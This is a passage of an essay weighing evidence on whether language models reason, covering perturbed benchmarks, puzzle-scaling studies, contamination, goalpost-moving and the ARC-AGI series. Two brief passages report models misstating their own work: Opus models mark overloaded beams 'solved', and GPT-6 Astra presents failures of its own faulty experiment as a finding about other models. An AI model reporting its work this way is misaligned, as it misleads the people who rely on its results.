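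Gemma 2 27B got 90% of the original problems right and 87.6% of the versions with new numbers. A model that could only recall answers would have scored close to zero on the new versions, because their answers were different. The original data also included a negligible drop for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general claim that language models of 2024 could not reason, though it does show that some small ones were fragile.

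### One irrelevant sentence

Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy far more. Accuracy fell in every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this way, by more than 65% in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and substantially even in o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Models mostly did no better when first shown eight solved versions of the same question, or eight other questions whose solutions ignored an irrelevant sentence. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine this part of the study or the part with added clauses. A fall of that size on a hundred questions is much too large to put down to luck, so this is the result from *GSM-Symbolic* that best supports the sceptics.

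Newer models do much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven families of changes to the same 100 problems, gradually increasing the strength of each change. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini, which was small and by then old, collapsed when irrelevant context was added.

Tests in formal logic show similar results. In *QMFOL* (2026), models had to draw conclusions from rules, with up to 20 irrelevant rules mixed in. Accuracy fell as irrelevant rules were added, but it fell least for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the models, many of them small enough to run on one computer, stayed accurate on a four-step deduction with 32 irrelevant rules, and at least five were still perfect with 128. However, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which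 was trained to write out its steps, fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, so this training doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore irrelevant rules.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models lost accuracy and wrote more as irrelevant material became more similar to the question. Making the material longer didn't have the same effect on how much they wrote. The models seem to have treated the similar material as useful. This is roughly what the pattern-matching account predicts, but a person sorting through papers would also spend longest on the ones that looked relevant.

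### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 a team at Apple with several of the same members published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which drew much more public attention. The team kept the rules of a puzzle fixed and made the puzzle bigger, reasoning that a model that had learned the method should be able to keep applying it.

They used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

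The researchers tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, giving each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they were well below their length limits. Supplying the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

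*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple's researchers had tested such cases and counted every answer as a failure. In their revised paper, they leave these cases out and argue that the finding stands because most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

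Lawsen also argued, less convincingly, that models stopped because they would run out of space. At about ten tokens (pieces of text) per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was around 64,000. By Lawsen's own corrected calculation, space becomes a problem only at about 13 disks. Lawsen then suggested that models *choose* to stop early, quoting one that declined to list every move "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but it doesn't by itself explain why the first illegal move in Apple's eight-disk attempts typically came after about 40 moves.

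When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, several models did very well. Lawsen acknowledges that the trials were few. The models could also have recalled such a program, since many textbooks and websites include one. The result shows that the models could state the method, but it does little to separate reasoning from memory.

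Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep the answers from running out of space in Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. But in River Crossing, the model succeeded when it was given only solvable cases, even with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

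The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests. The boat holds four, so the model can keep repeating one procedure, in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, which have few solutions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat cases, which include Apple's three-pair puzzle. Failure on that puzzle was therefore a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

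### Many small slips

Raju and Netrapalli offered a different explanation for the Hanoi collapse. They asked models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle and labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. They also told the models to choose each disk by writing the move's number in binary and finding the last 1. For move 6, which is 110, the last 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. The models only had to apply this rule, but accuracy collapsed as before.

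They think small errors build up in the part of the network that picks out which earlier text is relevant, until one of them is large enough to change the output. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and a number *q* of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. A graph of these numbers would look like a sudden collapse, although the model's noise rate never changes. The general formula fitted most of the eight tasks in the study well, including list reversal and multiplication. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted once the prompt made the model follow one fixed procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of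 different lengths.

Frequent slips could explain two of Apple's findings. One is that models make mistakes early, which a shortage of space can't explain. If half of all attempts go wrong within 40 moves, and the risk per move stays constant, only about 1% will get through 255. The other is that supplying the method didn't help, as it wouldn't if a model already knew the method but made mistakes in carrying it out. Slips don't so easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

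Psychologists distinguish competence, the ability a system has, from performance, what it shows under particular conditions. A person who knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi would probably also make a mistake if they had to write out 1,023 moves without disks to look at, and we would say that they lost their place. The same may be true of the models, but if a defender blames *every* failure on slips, no result could show that a model lacks competence. Raju and Netrapalli avoid this problem because their formula predicts how quickly accuracy should fall, and results can contradict that prediction, as they did for Gemini's addition.

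Stronger models can solve harder puzzles before their accuracy collapses, so the limit Apple found was not permanent. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple originally tested, typically broke down between the first and third levels, while GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth on most puzzles before its accuracy fell. Models got furthest on puzzles that repeat one pattern, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and broke down sooner on those with many constraints or possible moves. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 Pro. Any system that sometimes makes mistakes will eventually fail if a problem is long enough, so we can conclude little from the existence of a limit alone.

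### Proofs that a program checks

Most of these tests are scored only on the final answer or the list of moves. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) instead asked models for proofs that a program could check line by line. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks, including writing proofs, finding errors and filling gaps. Most of the tasks use a small formal language whose symbols have no subject matter. The checker accepts a line only if a rule allows it, such as the rule that derives B from A and "if A then B".

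A program therefore judges the arguments by applying the rules of logic, and no human grader or other language model has to decide whether they are convincing. The design also removes most of the help a model could get from remembered facts. It can't remove all of it, since logic textbooks are full of proofs in similar notation, but a model that knows the rules still has to work out which to apply next.

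Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%, although the three are within four points of one another on a well-known mathematics benchmark. On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and its o4-mini 6%, although o4-mini had scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition. No model solved the most difficult tasks. A high score in competition mathematics was evidently a poor guide to proof-writing ability, but a score of 94% on new abstract proofs is hard to explain as recall.

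Models also often wrote proofs containing a faulty step that they rejected when they saw it on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability. It suggests that the models have some knowledge of the rule but don't reliably use it.

### When contamination is a testable explanation

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants, in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, since developers train models on much of the public internet, where people post benchmark questions. A high score may then reflect memory, even if the model could have solved the problems without having seen them.

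Researchers can test whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training. Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the questions. Others can write new questions of the same style and difficulty and see whether scores fall. GSM1K is a set of such questions, modelled on the benchmark GSM8K. Researchers can also compare an older exam with one held after the training data ended. Shojaee and colleagues made a similar comparison using AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but the models scored lower, as would be expected if the older questions had been in their training data. This result is suggestive but far from conclusive, because each year's AIME has only 30 questions and models may not find the same topics hard as people do.

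The same paper also offers a looser version of the argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. That may be true, but River Crossing also takes some searching, while the Tower of Hanoi requires almost no decisions. The researchers didn't count how often either puzzle appears in the training data, so the results fit both explanations.

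A claim of contamination can't be tested if the critic answers every success by saying that something similar must have been in the training data, because trillions of pieces of text always include something similar. To make the claim testable, the critic has to say how similar the text must be and what would count as not finding it. Companies that keep their training data secret share the blame, because outsiders can't search it. Recall alone still can't explain some successes, such as solving an open problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026.

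Training on similar problems could also explain why scores recover in newer models. *GSM-Symbolic* has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained these models on problems with irrelevant sentences. The models may then have learned to ignore such sentences in school problems without getting better at judging relevance elsewhere. Testing them with a kind of distraction that nobody has published yet would show whether this is the case.

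### People fail altered problems too

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the performance of a grade-school student with real mathematical understanding wouldn't vary as much as the models' did when only the names in a problem changed. They expected this but did not measure it, and research on people suggests caution about such expectations.

Around 1980, mathematics educators in Grenoble told 97 French primary-school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an answer from those numbers. A common explanation is that school problems had taught them to expect an answer that uses every number given. Mirzadeh and colleagues explain the kiwi mistake in nearly the same way, suggesting that the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them.

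Adults' answers also depend on what a problem is about, even when its logic stays the same. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Only about one adult in ten gives the correct answer, A and 7. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show drinks and ages, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage person.

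A drop in accuracy on altered problems isn't enough to show that a system doesn't reason, because most adults fail such problems too, and few people would conclude that most adults don't reason. A sceptic can still look for differences in how people and models fail. Most adults see their mistake with the cards once someone explains it, and a pupil who has seen eight solved versions of the kiwi problem would probably stop subtracting the small kiwis. Several models in 2024 kept subtracting them. That comparison would be better evidence than the drop alone, but it needs results from pupils who have taken the same test.

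### What a drop in accuracy can show

If accuracy falls on altered problems by more than chance would produce, the original score must have depended partly on something the alteration changed. That may have been a memorised answer, but it may also have been small numbers, a familiar layout or a short solution. Researchers have to measure the possible causes separately to tell which it was.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, used engineering problems, some of which had no valid answer. They gave 12 recent models loads for a steel beam or speeds for a spinning disk, set at known distances above or below the point of failure. Above that point, at least one of the requested quantities doesn't exist, so the right response is to say so, as it is in the captain's age problem.

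Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams, and Opus 4.8 rejected none. Yet in separate questions both models calculated the collapse load to within a tiny fraction of a percent, and the beams they accepted were loaded 10 to 30% beyond it. In some replies they stated that the load was too high but still marked the problem "solved". On a new set of designs, Opus 5 rejected every impossible one when Yang and Wang asked only whether it was feasible, including those it accepted when they asked for a full answer. The newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 20 of the original impossible beams without needing the narrower question.

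Opus 5 therefore had the competence, but whether it showed depended on how the question was asked. An engineer who relied on its full answers would still have a collapsed beam, so the failure matters for predicting what a model will do, whatever its cause. If we want to know whether the model *can* reason about a problem, one success under fair conditions may count for more than several failures, as long as memory and luck can't explain the success.

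A score that holds up when the problems are altered is also limited evidence of reasoning. It rules out the shortcut the alteration was meant to block, but the model may be using another that works equally well on both versions. Each new kind of alteration rules out one more shortcut, so a critic can reasonably ask for another test.

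## When it is right to change the test

Scientists can have good reasons to replace a test, such as a success that taught them something about it, but a critic who can always ask for another test never has to admit that a machine reasons. In a 2022 debate about OpenAI's GPT-3, the psychologist Steven Pinker defended two critics who had challenged such models with questions that required common sense. He argued that scientists shouldn't expect one benchmark to settle an empirical question permanently, because their instruments and tests have to become more sensitive as they learn more.

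### Why a test can work for people but not for machines

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people say it measures. People who do well on one reasoning test usually do well on others, but that is evidence only about people, so researchers have to establish a test's validity for machines separately. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a thesis on evaluating AI systems, lists construct validity as one of several checks, along with whether a test's results match those of other tests.

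François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a computer. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using a general ability that could have learned many other things. Engineers can give a machine the same skill without that ability, by writing their own knowledge into the program or by training it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet says these methods let them reach any level of skill they like.

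Chollet also answers McCorduck's complaint about the chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking". He thinks people who make this complaint confuse a process with its product. Writing a chess program takes intelligence, but that intelligence belongs to the researchers. He concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new ones. The argument fits Deep Blue, whose engineers supplied most of its chess knowledge. It fits AlphaZero less neatly, because that program learned chess from the rules. Chollet would have to reply that it needed tens of millions of practice games.

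### How much a pass should change someone's mind

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a new machine has some general reasoning ability. A machine with the ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a machine without it would pass 5% of the time. If the machine passes, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that it has the ability:

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

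Among 1,000 such machines, 100 would have the ability, and 90 of those would pass. Another 45 would pass without having it. So 90 of the 135 machines that pass, or two thirds, would have the ability.

Now suppose other researchers write programs that use narrow tricks, and find that these pass 80% of the time. Of the 900 machines without the ability, 720 would now pass. The probability that the machine has the ability falls to 90 / 810, or about 0.11, barely above the researcher's estimate before the test. The machine's result hasn't changed, but the researcher has learned that it is much weaker evidence of the ability, and is right to ask for a different test.

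A critic can also reach the 80% dishonestly, or at least carelessly. Suppose the critic starts by assuming that a machine that passed has no general ability. The critic then infers that machines without the ability can pass, and probably often do, so the pass proves almost nothing and this machine probably lacks the ability. Nobody in this case has seen a narrow program pass, so the 80% rests only on the assumption it is used to defend. The same argument would work against any machine and any test.

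An unexpected pass can still justify some suspicion of the test. Suppose the researcher had thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the test was weak, with narrow programs passing 80% of the time, and a 90% chance that it was sound, with only 5% passing. On average, a machine without the ability would then pass 12.5% of the time. A pass should raise the researcher's probability that the machine has the ability from 0.1 to 0.44, and the probability that the test is weak from 0.1 to 0.4. Lowering the probability of the ability to 0.11, as if the test were known to be weak, would require independent evidence about narrow methods, such as a program that passes by a known trick.

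### Whether the change leads to new predictions

Scientists rarely drop a theory the first time an observation contradicts it, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when they are right to adjust it instead. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated the planet's position, and Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune. Followers of Ptolemy, by contrast, kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits, which accounted for what astronomers had already seen but predicted nothing new. Lakatos called the Newtonian kind of research programme progressive and the Ptolemaic kind degenerating. The Substack essay *Summits and Goalposts* (gus1365199, 2026) applies this distinction to AI.

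On this view, critics may change a test after a machine passes it if they say what was missing, build a way to measure it and predict what will happen. They are moving the goalposts if they only add a reason why the latest success doesn't count.

A new prediction can still be wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of the Neptune calculations, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. So Lakatos also required some of the new predictions to come true. In AI, a critic can easily make a prediction that comes true, because current machines will fail almost any sufficiently hard test for a while. To count for much, the prediction has to follow from the reason for changing the test. If a critic says that models relied on a particular shortcut, the models should fail on questions where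 the shortcut doesn't help, even if people find those questions no harder.

The essay also describes a student with close friends online who noticed, only after AI companions appeared, that they had always assumed such friends would meet up if they were ever in the same town. The essay concludes that the student discovered a criterion they already held. That may be so, but people can also convince themselves afterwards that they had always held a convenient criterion. One check is to apply the criterion to people. Pen friends who can never meet, because one is in prison or too ill to travel, still seem to be friends.

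In his letter, Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders of smaller ones. He also wrote that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or draft a legal brief, except to show off the program, which he attributed to its inability to represent intentions. People now use its successors for both, so either the models acquired some such ability or the work didn't require it. But Pinker's main question was whether people produce language the way GPT-3 does, and he had other evidence on that question. GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly fluent in three. A later model's success at writing email doesn't affect that argument, and he had said in advance that it wouldn't.

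### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with a test that used pairs of sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". The machine has to say what "it" refers to. Changing one word switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, and readers see this at once because they know about objects and containers. Levesque named the pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair in 1972 about a refused permit and a fear of violence. Bender adapted that pair for her prediction about translation.

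Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern published a collection of schemas in 2012. They tried to choose sentences that a program couldn't resolve from statistics about which words occur together. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast would be a bad choice, because writers mention speed with racecars far more often than with school buses. In a 2016 competition, the best program got about 58% right. By 2019, language models trained further on such sentences scored more than 90%, close to the human score.

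Davis had helped design the test, so his later view of it can be compared with his earlier one. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, he, Morgenstern and three colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that the machines therefore had common sense. They concluded that the test had been a poorer proxy for common sense than its designers thought.

They had independent reasons to think so. Some of the published schemas contained word associations that the designers had tried to avoid. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that models could beat chance even after the researchers removed words a reader would need to work out the answer. This is direct evidence that the models were using a shortcut, like the narrow programs in the probability example.

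The suspicion also led to a successful prediction. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems from which they had filtered out those that a program could solve by association. People got 94% right and the best models at most 79%, so removing the shortcut lowered the models' scores more than people's. By 2023, though, GPT-4 was getting 87.5%. Someone who still explains a high score by word associations has to show that the filter missed some, and can't rely on the 2019 results alone.

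### Gilestro's checklist

Gilestro is more concerned with critics who would never accept any evidence. In what he calls the mimicry trap, people define intelligence so that certain beings cannot have it, then treat anything those beings achieve as imitation. His main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent citizens had to sign a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson later called the poems "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because Jefferson had already decided what an African could do. Gilestro says that the moral situations are not comparable, and that he is comparing only the form of the argument.

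His checklist has seven tests for an argument that denies intelligence:

| Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | The critic can't name any result that would change the conclusion |
| Consistency | The critic holds people or animals to a lower standard |
| Goalposts | The critic drops a test once a machine passes, without a principled reason |
| Mechanism | The objection is to how the machine works, not to what it does |
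| Exposure | Learning counts as contamination in a machine and as education in a person |
| Invisible absence | The output looks intelligent but supposedly lacks some unobservable quality |
| What the thing is | The conclusion follows from the machine's nature, whatever it does |

Gilestro thinks that an argument with several of these features is probably a rationalisation, though he grants that a fair criticism may have some of them. He doesn't say how many are too many, and good arguments can have quite a few. In Block's story, Jones seems brilliant at chess because he repeats each grandmaster's moves against the other. The objection to Jones has two of the features, because it is about how he chooses his moves and it denies him a skill that they appear to show. Yet the objection is right, and anyone can check it by making him play one grandmaster alone.

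Gilestro is least fair to the objection that a high score may come from contamination. He calls it "unfalsifiable by design", but later praises researchers who investigated it. Their system, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, worked through 700 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced five solutions that seemed new. The researchers then searched the model's reasoning for signs that it had retrieved these solutions. Gilestro concludes that contamination "can be empirically investigated", which contradicts his earlier claim.

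Gilestro also says that nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books. That is true, but examiners do throw out the results of pupils who saw the questions beforehand, and it is consistent to treat machines the same way. Gilestro stresses success in novel situations when he defines intelligence, so he too needs to know how new a question was to the machine.

The checklist works better on one of his recent examples, a 2025 paper by Loru and colleagues about judging the reliability of news sites. By Gilestro's account, six language models agreed with professional raters on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites, while ordinary people did about as well as chance. Loru and colleagues still described the models' judgement as simulated because the models relied on word associations, and Gilestro complains that they never said what result would count as real judgement. A stronger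 version of their criticism would pass the Lakatos-style test by predicting that, if the models are going by what other people wrote about well-known sites, they should do much worse on new sites or on articles with the names removed.

Davis's change of mind about Winograd schemas would fail the goalposts test if the test did not allow changes made for a principled reason. That exception makes the test fair, but the reader has to judge which reasons are principled, and the checklist was supposed to help with that judgment. Boghossian's definition of inference would also set off several warnings, since no performance by a machine could satisfy it, although he openly stipulates the definition and published it long before the machines' successes. The checklist is useful for finding questions to put to a critic. Counting the warning signs is much less useful, because a critic who can't name any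 evidence that would matter is far more seriously at fault than one who is interested in how the machine works.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet went further than criticising old tests. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and published a set of tasks to measure it. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance and the level of skill it requires, his formula credits a system on each task in proportion to

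generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test go beyond those the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

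Chollet's definition doesn't quite match ordinary usage. People would hesitate to call a scientist unintelligent for taking thirty years to become brilliant, and a system that learned slowly might still reason well once it had learned. But he published the definition in November 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so he can't have designed it to exclude the language models now in dispute.

His tasks are called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI. Each consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair an input and an output. In a simple task, the inputs might show green lines on a black background, while in the outputs every area the lines enclose has turned yellow. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The tasks involve no language and draw only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as the idea of an object, or of inside and outside. Each task has its own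 rule, so memorising the solution to one should not help much with the next.

### Three versions and their scores

Machines did badly on the first version for years. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In a statement that Willison (2024) reprinted, Chollet said language models had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, but not on the hidden ones. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important" increase and said everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change.

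The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 three months later. Its tasks used the same kind of grid but combined several rules, and people took about five minutes on average to solve each one, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% with a system that can run without an internet connection.

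By then the Foundation had a further reason to distrust both versions. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could get round them. The developer uses a model to generate and solve new puzzles in the same style, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the correct ones. After millions of puzzles, few hidden tasks would still be unfamiliar. The paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that something like this had happened. The Foundation had given the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but its reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This shows that its training data included ARC material, as one would expect since much of that material is public, but not how much of its score came from practice on similar puzzles.

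By Gilestro's exposure test, the Foundation's complaint would be a warning sign. But under Chollet's definition, a test must also measure the amount of practice. Solving one more ARC puzzle wouldn't be impressive for a person who had practised on a million of them.

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 board and has a few actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use this on harder levels. Each level is scored on efficiency, so if a good human player finished it in *h* actions and the machine took *a*, the machine gets (*h* / *a*)², up to a limit slightly above 1. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

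| Version | What the solver has to do | People | Machines at first | Best machines by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few grids | On average 76% and 64% on two public sets | 0% (GPT-3, in 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Infer and combine several rules | Some people solved each task | Below 10% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn an unexplained game | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.5% | 100% |

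The machine scores in the last column come from ARC Prize's results page, and the human averages for the first version from a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues. The human and machine figures don't measure the same thing. People could solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, though not every person solved them all, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk on the test. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version, it exaggerated a real gap by announcing that "Humans score 100%" and that the best AI systems scored 0.26%. The 100% meant that at least two of the ten people who tried each game had finished it, while the 0.26% was a squared measure of efficiency. An ordinary player who finished every game in twice the standard number of actions would have scored 25% on that measure.

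The results suggest that ARC-AGI-3 measures something the first two versions missed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55%. Some of that difference may come from how much of their earlier thinking the models could keep between moves, which turned out to affect scores a great deal.

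### After a machine passed ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the Foundation's standard conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both figures. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the second condition is arguably the fairer comparison with humans. With that software and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. However, it cost far more, roughly $340 a game against about $13 for a human tester, and the score doesn't count how long a machine thinks between actions.

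The Foundation had stated in advance, in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, that a system would beat the test by matching human efficiency on games it had never seen. It had also expected that even a machine that could finish the games would still need many more actions than a person. This prediction followed from its reasons for building the test, and it failed within six months. ARC Prize acknowledged the failure, and accepted that Astra "clears this bar" and had made real progress towards generalisation.

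The ARC Prize Foundation did not accept that Astra was an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It pointed out that it had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove this, so it was not adding a new condition. But its emphasis did change. A few months earlier, its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had said that the games made "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". After Astra passed, the Foundation stressed that the games were tightly bounded and did not represent the complexity of the real world. Both statements can be true, but a reader of the earlier one would have expected a pass to mean more.

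gus1365199 judges the ARC series progressive, because each version measures something definite instead of merely denying that the last success counted. The essay appeared while the best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but its verdict survives their success fairly well. The definition has stayed the same since 2019. The Foundation had also released trial games for the third version in July 2025, when machines were still failing the second. It was evidently not waiting for a success before it thought of something else to ask for.

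A series like this still needs a stopping condition, or there will always be another version. Chollet offered one in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That condition is fair and testable. But the Foundation now says it is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Most people could not do well on either. A test of these abilities might be worth having, but failing it would no longer show that machines lack something ordinary people have.

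### High scores and ordinary work

The model that passed ARC-AGI-3 also solved nearly all of one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes FrontierMath as a collection of original problems that professional mathematicians wrote and checked. The top-tier problems can take experts weeks. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch had changed the test in June by correcting errors in 42% of its problems, which helped the machines, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

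Contamination is an obvious worry because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withheld some to check for this. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the top-tier problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. The difference could be luck, as there were only 48 problems, but contamination would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI had.

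Epoch has since introduced a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems that no one had solved by August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Using harder problems is a sensible way to keep comparing systems once the old test is saturated. But solving them would be an absurd criterion for reasoning, since nearly every mathematician alive would fail it.

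Epoch's tests of AI models on its own work give a more serious reason to doubt what these scores mean. Its researchers gave the models tasks like those its staff do, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks. The top models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this score did not mean the work was 65% successful, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece.

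One of Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to whether it reasons. While running an experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Most people who could solve research problems in mathematics would probably have looked for a fault in the experiment first, though experienced scientists have made the same kind of mistake.

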